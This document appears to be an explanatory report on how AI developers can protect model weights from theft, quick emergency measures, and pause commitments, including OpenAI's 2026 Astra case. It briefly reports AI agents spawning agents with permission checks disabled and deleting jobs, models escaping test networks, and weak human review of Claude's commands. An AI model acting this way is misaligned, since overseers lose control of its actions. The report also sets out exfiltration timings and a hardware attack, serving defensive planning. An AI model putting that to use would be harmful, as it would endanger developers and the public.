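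### Whether anyone can keep a state out

AI Lab Watch argues that developers aren't even trying to reach adequate security. It compared their published policies before Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026 and found plans for about SL3 or SL4. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for models that could do AI research with almost no human involvement, while OpenAI's standard was too vague to match to a level. AI Lab Watch considers these levels far too low for models that greatly accelerate AI research. If a rival could steal such a model at once, the developer would have no lead to use for safety work. The blog says companies plan for so little because SL5 would slow down any company that adopted it alone, so all of them would have to adopt it together.

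Part of that criticism is now outdated, since people from the leading developers have helped draft an SL5 standard and Anthropic is testing isolated systems. But neither activity commits a company to reaching SL5 by any date.

Others think developers should not aim so high, because they believe that AI systems can't be protected from the most capable states or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage calls these people "security doomers", but he takes their case seriously. A state can try many routes and needs only one to work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars and succeeded even though Iran had worked hard to protect the site.

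Brundage replies that developers don't have to protect everything, and that weights are unusually well suited to protection. They are very large, and almost nobody who uses a model needs to handle them directly, even among the company's own researchers. A developer can therefore let questions and answers through while making it very hard to send the weights out. A rough calculation supports this. Over a connection limited to one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to send. The same connection carries roughly 20,000 words a second, enough for 1,000 researchers to receive 20 words a second each. It would be far too slow for a service with millions of customers, so the approach suits a model that only the company's staff use.

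Brundage also points out that owners of the private keys that underpin secure web browsing routinely keep them safe, even though the keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Weights are harder to protect, because a developer needs them loaded on thousands of chips all day, while the owner of a key can lock it in a vault and rarely take it out. A slow connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so Brundage wants armed guards and several witnesses whenever anyone goes near the chips.

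He counts security as successful if stealing a model costs much more than recreating it. That might deter a rival with plenty of chips and engineers, but a state that can't buy the chips to train its own model would still have a reason to steal one, whatever the cost.

Brundage is probably right that strong protection for weights is possible in principle, but the pessimists may still be right about the next two years. Writing soon after the release of GPT-4.5, he acknowledged that one of the main technologies he relies on, chips that keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner, did not yet work for production-size models.

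Brundage would not try to protect most research methods. He expects that doing so would cost too much, because an employee can carry a method away in their head. RAND lists 44 ways to steal such methods and agrees that they are harder to protect than weights, but it calls the problem "not intractable".

Most of these writers want governments to help. Brundage proposes public money for research on secure chips and for shared software, so that companies don't each have to solve the same problem alone. Rosen wants companies to have access to classified assessments of the threat. Gupta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A legal requirement would also ease the competitive problem, because companies wouldn't fall behind by obeying a rule that also bound their rivals.

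Lawmakers would need a standard to refer to, and official ones are at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still an initial draft for public comment in July, with only basic recommendations. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that existing standards don't cover checkpoint protection well enough. It also warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary company may not handle the volume of data in an AI data centre.

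## Protections that can be added within days or weeks

Interim measures can make theft less likely while a developer works towards SL3 or SL5. Suppose they cut the invented theft rate from 0.10 to 0.03 a year during a nine-month SL3 programme. The chance of theft over the nine months is 7.2% without the measures, 4.5% if they take four months to put in place, and 2.5% if they take two weeks. A rough version introduced quickly can therefore reduce the risk more than a polished version that takes months.

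### Finding and deleting copies

The other measures protect only known copies, so the developer should start by listing every copy of the weights. Staff can search storage systems for very large files and ask each team and partner what it holds. They can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and look for other files with the same hash. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this search finds only exact copies, not earlier, compressed or fine-tuned versions.

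A usable list of where copies of the weights are kept might take a few days to compile if the company stores most things centrally, and it requires little besides staff time. The list doesn't prevent theft by itself, and few people should see it because it would show a thief where to find the weights.

Existing records may not be much help in finding every copy of a model. RAND recommends a central inventory of production models, but a researcher's experimental copy might not count as a production model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) groups the company's models into categories without listing each one, which is reasonable for assessing risk but doesn't help locate files. The report does show how widely one model can spread. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Government versions of other Claude models ran in Amazon's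 clouds for secret and top-secret work, where Anthropic did not monitor how people used them.

Once the developer has the list, it can delete the copies it doesn't need. In the earlier example, the main copy contributed 0.02 expected thefts a year and 20 others contributed 0.004 each. Deleting 15 of the 20 would lower the total rate from 0.10 to 0.04, and the chance of theft over a year from 9.5% to 3.9%. Deleting copies helps against every kind of thief, but especially against those who can't reach the main copy and look for a badly guarded one instead.

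Deletion takes hours or days and may leave researchers unable to repeat old experiments. It also conflicts with RAND's advice that developers back up weights regularly. Two encrypted backups in separate buildings would probably be enough to guard against accidents.

Deleted copies of the weights may still be recoverable. Cloud storage can keep deleted files for days or weeks so customers can restore them, and a computer often marks the space as free but leaves the data there until something overwrites it. Deleting in a hurry can also destroy evidence, so the developer should first save its access logs and a record of where each copy was. It may have no other way to find out whether someone has already stolen the weights.

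### Cutting off staff, partners and software accounts

The developer can start withdrawing access on the first day, before the list of copies is complete. Removing most employees' access protects against insiders and against outsiders who steal an employee's login. But some research stops, and the engineers who keep their access have to do jobs that others used to do.

Partners need the same treatment. Closing a known route to a model is fast, but finding it can take much longer. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been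 accessible for about two of them. The contractors could use the models but did not get any weights, according to rud.is.

Cloud companies are harder to drop because they own the machines that run the model. Removing the weights from the provider with the weakest security would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would lose computing capacity and might break contracts with customers.

Automated jobs and AI agents also have access, through their own accounts, which may stay open after an employee leaves. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Nobody was monitoring them, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The agents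 are not known to have touched any weights. If a developer removes 180 people from its access list but leaves their automated jobs running, those jobs may still have access.

Three of the controls that Anthropic listed in February make a stolen login less useful. Users of powerful cloud accounts must verify their identity every hour. Only company-approved devices can log in to systems containing weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations requested from outside approved network locations, even if the login is valid. A company that already manages its devices and cloud accounts centrally could probably switch on basic versions of these controls within two weeks, although they would lock out some legitimate users. The controls don't stop a thief who takes over an approved laptop inside the office network, or one who sets up another way in before the next hourly check.

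### Using the model less

The developer can stop nonessential internal use of the model and switch off the machines that run it for employees, which are often research machines with weaker protection than the public service. This also stops an insider from putting dangerous questions to a version without guardrails, and it makes suspicious activity easier to spot because there is less ordinary activity around it.

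The developer can withdraw the model from staff use in a day, but this may disrupt work more than any other quick measure. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 heavily for coding and producing data, and that its uses included security work. Withdrawing a model like that could slow down the people trying to protect it. An older model could take over much of the work, and the developer could keep the new one for a short list of tasks, such as assessing its dangers.

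Switching off the servers and cancelling the keys works better than a memo asking people to stop using the model, because someone with a deadline will ignore the memo. Exceptions also weaken the restriction, since every team can explain why its own use is essential. One senior person should decide on exceptions, and each should expire after a few days unless that person renews it.

### Requiring two people to approve access

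A two-person rule is meant to stop theft by a lone insider or by an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. Anthropic's automated version took far longer than two weeks to build, but a developer in a hurry can get part of the benefit in a few days by encrypting the stored weights and giving one team control of the storage and another the decryption key. Neither team can then take a usable copy alone. This arrangement slows down everyone who has a good reason to open the file, particularly at night.

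Approvers may also stop paying attention. When Anthropic looked at how employees check commands that Claude wants to run, the reviews appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly every command the employees saw was harmless. Requests for the weights should be much rarer, so each may get a closer look. That is another reason to shorten the access list first, since approvers will probably read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

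The rule can also miss people and programs that don't need to request access. An administrator might be able to change the approval system, and a program that loaded the weights before the rule took effect can keep running. The developer should restart such programs under the new rule and require a second person to approve any change to the approval system.

### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data, also called an egress limit, caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a remote thief who has beaten every other defence still needs a long time to get them out.

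A model with a trillion weights stored in one byte each is a one-terabyte file, half the size of the two-byte version in earlier examples. A byte is eight bits, so the thief has to send 8 trillion bits. This takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

The calculation assumes that the thief sends the whole file through a single connection, uses the full permitted speed day and night, and loses nothing to interruptions. It also assumes that the limit covers every way out. This table shows how the result changes when some of those assumptions change.

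| How the thief takes the one-terabyte model | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One connection limited to 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| The same connection, using a tenth of the limit to avoid notice | 93 days |
| The same connection at full speed, after compressing each weight to half a byte | 4.6 days |
| Compressed, through four connections that each have the same limit | 1.2 days |
| Copied to a portable drive at one gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |

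Compressing weights this much usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, but a thief may accept that. A thief who already has an earlier version might need to send only the differences. The third and fourth cases show why the developer should limit total outbound traffic across all connections, as well as the speed of each one. The developer also has to block the ports that an insider could plug a drive into.

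A limit slows a theft, which helps only if the developer notices the theft before it is complete. If nobody reads an alert for four days over a holiday weekend, the thief in the first case will have less than half the file, which is probably of little use, but the thief with four connections will have all of it.

The developer can also choose the minimum time a theft should take and calculate the limit from that. For the compressed weights to take at least 30 days to send out, total outgoing traffic would have to be limited to about 1.5 megabits per second. That is enough for a model that only staff use, but a million customers each receiving 20 words a second would need a gigabit per second for the answers alone. At that speed, a thief who managed to disguise the uncompressed weights as answers could send them out in 2.2 hours.

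A developer can set a rough limit on how fast data leaves through its main network exits within days. Lowering that limit takes much longer, because the developer has to find out which legitimate transfers it would block, such as backups or checkpoints moving between sites. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other new controls. It said that setting them up had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made a large theft slower and easier to detect. The public documents don't give the maximum transfer speed, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to copy Claude's weights out.

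### Disconnecting the machines

Disconnecting a research cluster from the internet goes further than limiting its connection, and a developer that owns the machines can do it in a day. This stops nearly all criminals who work remotely and makes theft much harder for states. It doesn't stop insiders or malware carried in on USB devices.

On rented machines, the developer can close the network routes it controls, but the cloud company still has its own connection for managing the hardware. The developer can't disconnect a public service without shutting it down.

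Isolation deprives researchers of online tools, remote work and easy software updates. Missing updates also make the machines less secure if they later go back online. In 2025, Anthropic said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw its egress limits as preparation for that. A developer in an emergency would have to make this change without that preparation, so it should probably begin with machines that hold the weights but do little urgent work.

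Some networks that people believe to be isolated are still connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Claude models in its hacking tests reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. A developer can catch simple mistakes like this by trying to reach the internet from inside the network, on the day it closes the connection and regularly afterwards. That test won't reveal an unknown flaw like the one OpenAI's models used to escape.

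### Moving the weights offline and dividing the key

If the developer can do without the model for a while, it can encrypt the weights, put them on drives in a safe and delete the online copies. Remote attackers, even those working for a state, then can't reach the weights, and anyone who steals the drives can't use them without the key.

The key now needs protecting, because a person who holds it alone could steal it, lose it or give it up under threat. The usual solution is to divide it among several people. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that lets a group choose how many members must cooperate to recover it. If two must cooperate, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets one point on the line. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height.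 Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. If three members must cooperate, the method uses a parabola instead of a line.

Suppose five people each hold part of a key. A thief has a 5% chance of corrupting each person, and each person has a 5% chance of losing their part, all independently. If any three parts can restore the key, the chances of theft and loss are each about 0.12%, compared with 5% if one person holds the whole key. Requiring all five parts would make theft almost impossible but raise the chance of losing the key to 22.6%, because one lost part would be enough. The five should work in different places and for different managers, because these figures don't hold if one thief can threaten them all in the same room.

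Encrypting and copying a terabyte takes less than a day, and the group can probably agree on its members and create the key within a week. Deleting the online copies will take longer if there are many. But nobody can then use the model, including people who want to study the danger or build defences against it, and the company loses any income from it.

The method is weakest when the whole key is in one place. A thief who controls the computer where the key is created or reassembled can copy it, so the members should do both on a new machine that has never been online. If a working copy remains on a server, a thief can steal that instead.

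### Why weights in use are harder to protect

Chips normally have to decrypt a model's weights before computing with them, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. While the model is in constant use, its decrypted weights stay in memory on every group of chips that runs a copy. Someone who controls a machine running the model may therefore be able to read the weights from memory without finding the key to the stored file.

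Confidential computing uses hardware to narrow this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read, nor can the operating system or administrators. Data is encrypted on its way to the protected area, and the hardware decrypts it only there. Some AI chips block access to the memory beside the processor instead of encrypting it.

The developer also needs to verify that a remote machine is in this protected state. In a step called attestation, the chip signs a record of the software it is running. A separate server checks the signature and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is on an approved list. If a cloud administrator changes the software so that it copies the weights, the server will not release the key.

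This is a real improvement for weights on rented machines. It protects against a curious administrator, another customer on the same hardware, and a hacker who has taken over the operating system. It does not protect against a flaw in the approved software or an employee with permission to change the approved list.

It is also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company presented an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between server processors and their memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD chips. They could also use such keys to fake the proof that an Nvidia AI chip was running in its protected mode. An ordinary criminal can't easily get equipment inside a guarded data centre, but a state or a team with the owner's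 help might.

A developer could move a small internal service to confidential computing within weeks if its chips and software already support it. Replacing chips or rewriting the software that spreads a model across many of them belongs with long-term hardening.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic's published descriptions of its controls give some sense of what a leading developer had ready before an emergency. Its May 2025 report described egress limits, two-person approval, and a block on unapproved programs, which stops much ordinary malware. Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing the code around model weights and security systems. Some changes need extra reviewers, and staff must sign their changes cryptographically so that others can tell who made them. Claude helps review routine changes to avoid delays.

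The February 2026 risk report lists the same ten controls as the August one. Apart from those already described, they include hardware keys that defeat fake login pages, rules that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's protected area, barriers between networks of different sensitivity, and central monitoring that looks for unusual activity.

Several of these protections would be useful in an emergency. The storage rule, for example, mostly requires changing settings, and it prevents new copies of the weights from appearing while staff are still deleting old ones. Barriers between networks take longer because engineers first have to learn which systems depend on each other.

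A list of controls shows little about how well they work. In 2025, Anthropic was still trying to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and outside auditors had found ways to improve the original design. Those are normal problems, and the company deserves some credit for mentioning them. A developer that adds the same controls in two weeks should expect more exceptions and will have had no audit.

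### What two weeks can achieve

A developer can begin logging every use of the known weight files within days, but complete monitoring takes much longer. Anthropic aims to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing this and the other goals it has set for models that can automate research.

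The entries below are rough judgements for a developer that already manages its devices and cloud accounts centrally.

| Area | Possible in two weeks | Not possible in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Find and delete most spare copies | Prove that none remain, or recover a stolen one |
| Access | Cut the list to a few dozen people and cancel old keys | Vet the people who remain |
| Approval | Require two people to open the stored file | Build approval into every research tool |
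| Outgoing data | Limit the main exits and set alerts | Make the limit low enough to protect a large public service |
| Isolation | Disconnect some research machines | Move all research to isolated networks |
| Storage | Lock away an encrypted copy and divide the key | Give the same protection to a copy in use |
| Chips | Turn on confidential computing for a small service that is ready for it | Replace chips or protect them from physical attack |
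| Monitoring | Log new uses of known copies | Recreate missing logs or cover all AI development |
| Thieves | Stop many criminals and make theft by a lone insider much harder | Reliably stop a state's top-priority operation while the model is in use |

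## Pausing work, withdrawing a model or deleting its weights

Emergency protections make theft harder while people keep training, using or selling a dangerous model. The developer can also stop some of that activity or, as the most drastic step, delete the weights. Pausing training, stopping internal use, delaying a release and locking the weights away affect a thief's chances very differently, though news reports tend to call any of them a pause.

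Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model that its staff use every day, and needs nine months to reach SL3. The model's theft rate is 0.10 a year, with 0.06 coming from the copies that staff use and 0.04 from the training cluster and stored copies. Releasing the model would add 0.05, because serving customers takes many more copies. A single encrypted copy in a safe, with the key divided among several people, would contribute 0.002. All these figures are invented.

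| Act | Theft rate per year afterwards | Chance of theft over the nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training | 0.10, as before | 7.2% |
| Stop internal use | 0.04 | 3.0% |
| Delay the release | 0.10, instead of 0.15 | 7.2%, instead of 10.6% |
| Lock one copy away and delete the rest | 0.002 | 0.15% |
| Delete every copy | 0 | 0% |

The table leaves out the months before the discovery. If the weights were four months old by then, there is a 3.3% chance that someone had already stolen them, and even deleting the weights would not undo that theft.

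### What a pause leaves exposed

A training pause stops the developer from creating more capable weights, but the latest checkpoint stays on the cluster so that training can resume, and a thief can take it as easily as before. The pause can help indirectly if engineers who would have been running the training work on security instead, and a cluster is easier to disconnect when nobody needs it. In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause, and to use the time to put the missing security measures in place while partners kept the models they already had.

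A pause before training begins, like the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, is more effective because no new weights exist yet.

Stopping internal use has a larger effect in the example because the developer also switches off the copies that staff were using. If the developer only closes employees' accounts and leaves the model loaded, an intruder can still read the weights from memory. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face breach. A deactivated model's weights can remain in storage.

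Delaying a release keeps the weights off the servers and cloud platforms that would run them for customers, but it doesn't make existing copies any safer. A limited release, in which only approved customers get the most dangerous functions, protects against misuse much better than against theft. Developers usually enforce such limits with filters, refusals and account checks, so the servers may hold equally capable weights whichever customers they serve.

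*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's safety policy, treats misuse of a model's biology and hacking skills as relatively low-stakes when the model runs only on the developer's servers. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse, in time for the developer to withdraw the model. That may be too optimistic, since the first attack could be large, and the argument doesn't apply to stolen weights, which the developer can't withdraw.

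Delay also harms people outside the company. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help the people who repair them, but not while it is withdrawn. If rivals or criminals will soon have a similar model, defenders lose part of their head start. A developer can reduce this harm by letting a few software maintainers send requests to a closely guarded copy, which needs far fewer machines than a public service.

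### Whether to delete the weights

Deleting a model's weights ends the risk of future theft only if it covers every copy, including those held by cloud companies and outside testers. Locking the weights away requires the same search for copies, because a thief could still use a forgotten copy on a research machine while the official one is in a safe. Deletion therefore improves on locking only by removing the small risk that someone steals the locked copy.

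That makes deletion hard to justify for a model the developer may want again. Suppose retraining it would cost $200 million, about what RAND reported for Gemini Ultra. Deleting the weights instead of locking them away removes a 0.15% chance of theft over nine months, so the average theft would have to do about $133 billion of damage for deletion to be worth it. If the alternative is leaving the model in daily use, the average theft would have to do about $2.8 billion of damage, not counting the value of that use. In an earlier example, the average theft cost $2 billion if one in a hundred led to a $200 billion catastrophe, and $20 billion if one in ten did. At $20 billion, deleting the model is better than leaving it in daily use, but locking it away is better than either.

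A locked copy also lets the developer finish its tests later. If criminals are found with what looks like a stolen version, investigators can compare it with the locked copy and find out what the thieves can do with it. A developer that deletes the weights should keep its test results and the file's hash, so that it can recognise an exact copy if one appears elsewhere.

The safe isn't enough in some situations. A state might detain the people who hold parts of the key, or a failing company might be unable to pay for guards or stop a buyer from taking over its files. The chance of theft also grows with time, reaching about 2% over ten years at a rate of 0.002 thefts a year. If nobody plans to use a dangerous model, keeping the locked copy carries that risk without any benefit.

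Deletion makes most sense for checkpoints and experimental versions that nobody will need again, because nobody would have to pay to retrain them. Requiring staff to delete them by a fixed date could remove many targets for theft without slowing research much.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It wanted to be able to make old models available again, and it noted that retiring them can hamper research. The commitment is harmless for most models, but it leaves a dangerous model's weights exposed to theft until security is adequate, however long that takes. At the time, Anthropic's own safety policy still required it to delete weights in some circumstances.

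Deleting the weights also leaves the developer's training method intact, so its staff could probably rebuild the model faster than they first built it. A rival state with large data centres could build it too if it stole the method, so deletion may only delay such a state. For a group without chips and engineers, deletion removes the easiest way to get the capability.

Deletion also achieves less when other developers have the same capability. If five developers hold similar models and each has an independent theft rate of 0.10 per year, the chance that a thief gets at least one of them within a year is 39%. Deleting one developer's weights lowers this only to 33%. If only one developer has the capability, deletion lowers the chance from 9.5% to zero, but that developer also has the most to lose by giving it up.

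Once an openly downloadable model has the same dangerous capability, stealing the weights does no further harm, at least through that capability. A rival's closed model doesn't have this effect, since its filters may still keep the dangerous answers from the public. If developers expect a comparable open model within six to 12 months, locking the weights away for that period gives nearly all the benefit of deleting them.

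### What developers have promised to do

The leading developers' policies have differed on what to do when security isn't ready. This table compares what they promise about further training and existing weights.

| Policy | Further training | Existing weights | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (2023) | Pause | Lock down access and consider deletion | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival |
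| Anthropic 2.2 (2025) | Train nothing as capable or more capable | Protect them equally well by quicker means, or delete them | A rival reaches the threshold without equivalent protection |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026) | Delay in two specified competitive situations | Keep at least ASL-3 protection | Other situations are left to judgement |
| OpenAI (2025) | Halt at the Critical level until standards are specified | Require safeguards during development | A rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
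| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A hold is one possible response | Recommended security levels | Adoption may depend on other developers |

In its first policy, Anthropic treated possessing a dangerous model as a risk separate from releasing it. If a test indicated dangerous capabilities before security was ready, staff would pause training and investigate. If it was a false alarm, they would write better tests and continue training. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place. The company would consider deleting the model only if it had already passed the dangerous level.

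The rules were milder for a model already on sale that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and look for serious dangers in existing use. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. It expected its testing buffer would usually make withdrawal unnecessary. Continuing to serve existing customers protects their businesses, but it leaves the weights on every machine that serves them.

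Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had the most definite rule about existing weights. If a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler but gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also train no model of comparable or greater capability until it met the standard. The company thought it would rarely have to delete weights.

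Under the requirement for equal assurance, a measure that halved the theft rate would not have been enough if the full standard would have cut it by 90%. Many of the protections a developer can add in two weeks would therefore have failed. Locking the weights offline might have passed, but the company would then have had to do without the model.

Version 3 replaced the general rule with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

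These commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, defined in the policy as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A late discovery that a model could help create a new biological weapon would not trigger them by itself. For that danger, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, while recommending that the whole industry have security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic may still choose to pause, and in April 2026 it added wording to make clear that it could do so whenever it thought that appropriate.

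If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. This requirement is a check on the executives, but it doesn't specify when either body should refuse.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs suitable security while OpenAI develops it and safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, this could let OpenAI resume development once it has written the standards down, before it has met them. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Together, these rules set a demanding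 standard if "sufficiently" has a clear meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to give, even at the High level.

Google DeepMind softened its commitment earlier than Anthropic did. Under the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, it would pause development or release if protections weren't ready, or take other steps to keep its models below the dangerous level. Under the February 2025 version, its response "may involve" a pause. The company also said that some protections do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

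### Why Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one company stops to improve its protections while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that stopped also loses its chance to study the most capable models and to influence policy. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

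Holden Karnofsky gives a fuller defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the company. He led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its weights against states once its models reached the next thresholds, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that they would do so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in time unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models severely enough to have a similar effect.

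Karnofsky doesn't think a pause by one company would have persuaded others to follow. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would have taken it as an opportunity, and governments might not have responded either. He fears that a company that stopped work over ambiguous test results would seem to be "crying wolf". He accepts that a pause by one company might someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want to promise one in advance.

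Karnofsky also thinks the old commitment distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require a very damaging pause, in which he saw little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure is still a serious problem, because staff who expect a finding of dangerous capabilities to trigger a damaging pause have a reason to make that finding later.

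The commitment may have distorted security work as well. Karnofsky thinks it led the company to concentrate on protecting weights and limiting outgoing data, possibly instead of making many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. Under the old policy, the work towards ASL-3 was urgent, but the next level seemed so far off that the company had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and gradual improvement.

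Critics objected to the loss of the promise and to what replaced it. thezvi writes that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. The new policy has no test that a model must pass before release, and it no longer requires Anthropic to stay financially and practically able to pause. He fears that a company that stops preparing for a pause won't seriously consider one. He points out that the new commitments don't cover the situation he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has worse protections.

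thezvi passes on another objection to Karnofsky's point about pressure. If Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a capability honestly when the result might force a pause, then its attempt to govern itself has failed. Removing the consequence may make the measurement more honest, but then nothing has to happen when the result is bad. Outside testers with access to the models would be a better answer to that problem, because they wouldn't lose revenue when a model failed.

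Most of this argument from competition concerns future training, and it is weaker for weights already on the server. Locking away or deleting a model that a company neither sells nor relies on gives its rivals very little. Anthropic could have dropped the promise to stop training and kept the rule in version 2.2 for models of that kind. For its main product, the rule would have harmed the company as much as a pause and created the same pressure not to find dangerous capabilities.

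### OpenAI and Astra, August and September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own policy to a model that already existed, the unreleased Astra. Over a few days, tests showed large advances in programming and hacking. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

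A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that Astra met either condition, because it couldn't rule out that the model did.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It also planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would run riskier tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios suggested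 this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

OpenAI had already paused some work after the Hugging Face breach in July, when it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed each project before letting it resume.

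On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of other Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in line. OpenAI wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

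OpenAI linked its slowdown to both the Astra finding and the Hugging Face breach, and later described the two-week pause as something it did after the breach. The length of the pause therefore doesn't show how long it took to secure Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI restricts the use of frontier models in its research clusters |
| 7 August | It announces that Astra may be Critical and pauses work that falls short of stricter controls |
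| 18 August | It discloses the two-week training pause, with the largest run still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical and announces a limited release |
| 3 September | It publishes Astra's safety report and begins the release |

The deciding evidence came from several tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a web page file.

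By then OpenAI believed its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. It planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions, and to let more defenders use them later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra's checkpoints were encrypted and had stricter access controls. OpenAI's staff had begun with restricted use of the model before it became more widely available. Some smaller experimental training runs remained on hold.

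### How far the Astra measures protected its weights

Many of OpenAI's changes were meant to stop its models from taking harmful actions on their own, which is a different problem from theft by people. The changes most relevant to theft were the encryption, the access controls and the separation of research machines from the internet. In its August post, OpenAI said it had designed the new network barriers so that breaking into one project or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. It had also reduced the number of accounts with permanent special privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These measures would hinder a thief who got into a research machine and tried to send the weights out.

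OpenAI's pause depended on conditions as well as dates. Only projects that met the new requirements could continue. A conditional pause gives every team a reason to finish its security work and avoids stopping safe projects along with unsafe ones. It also puts pressure on whoever sets the requirements to relax them, because that would let research resume.

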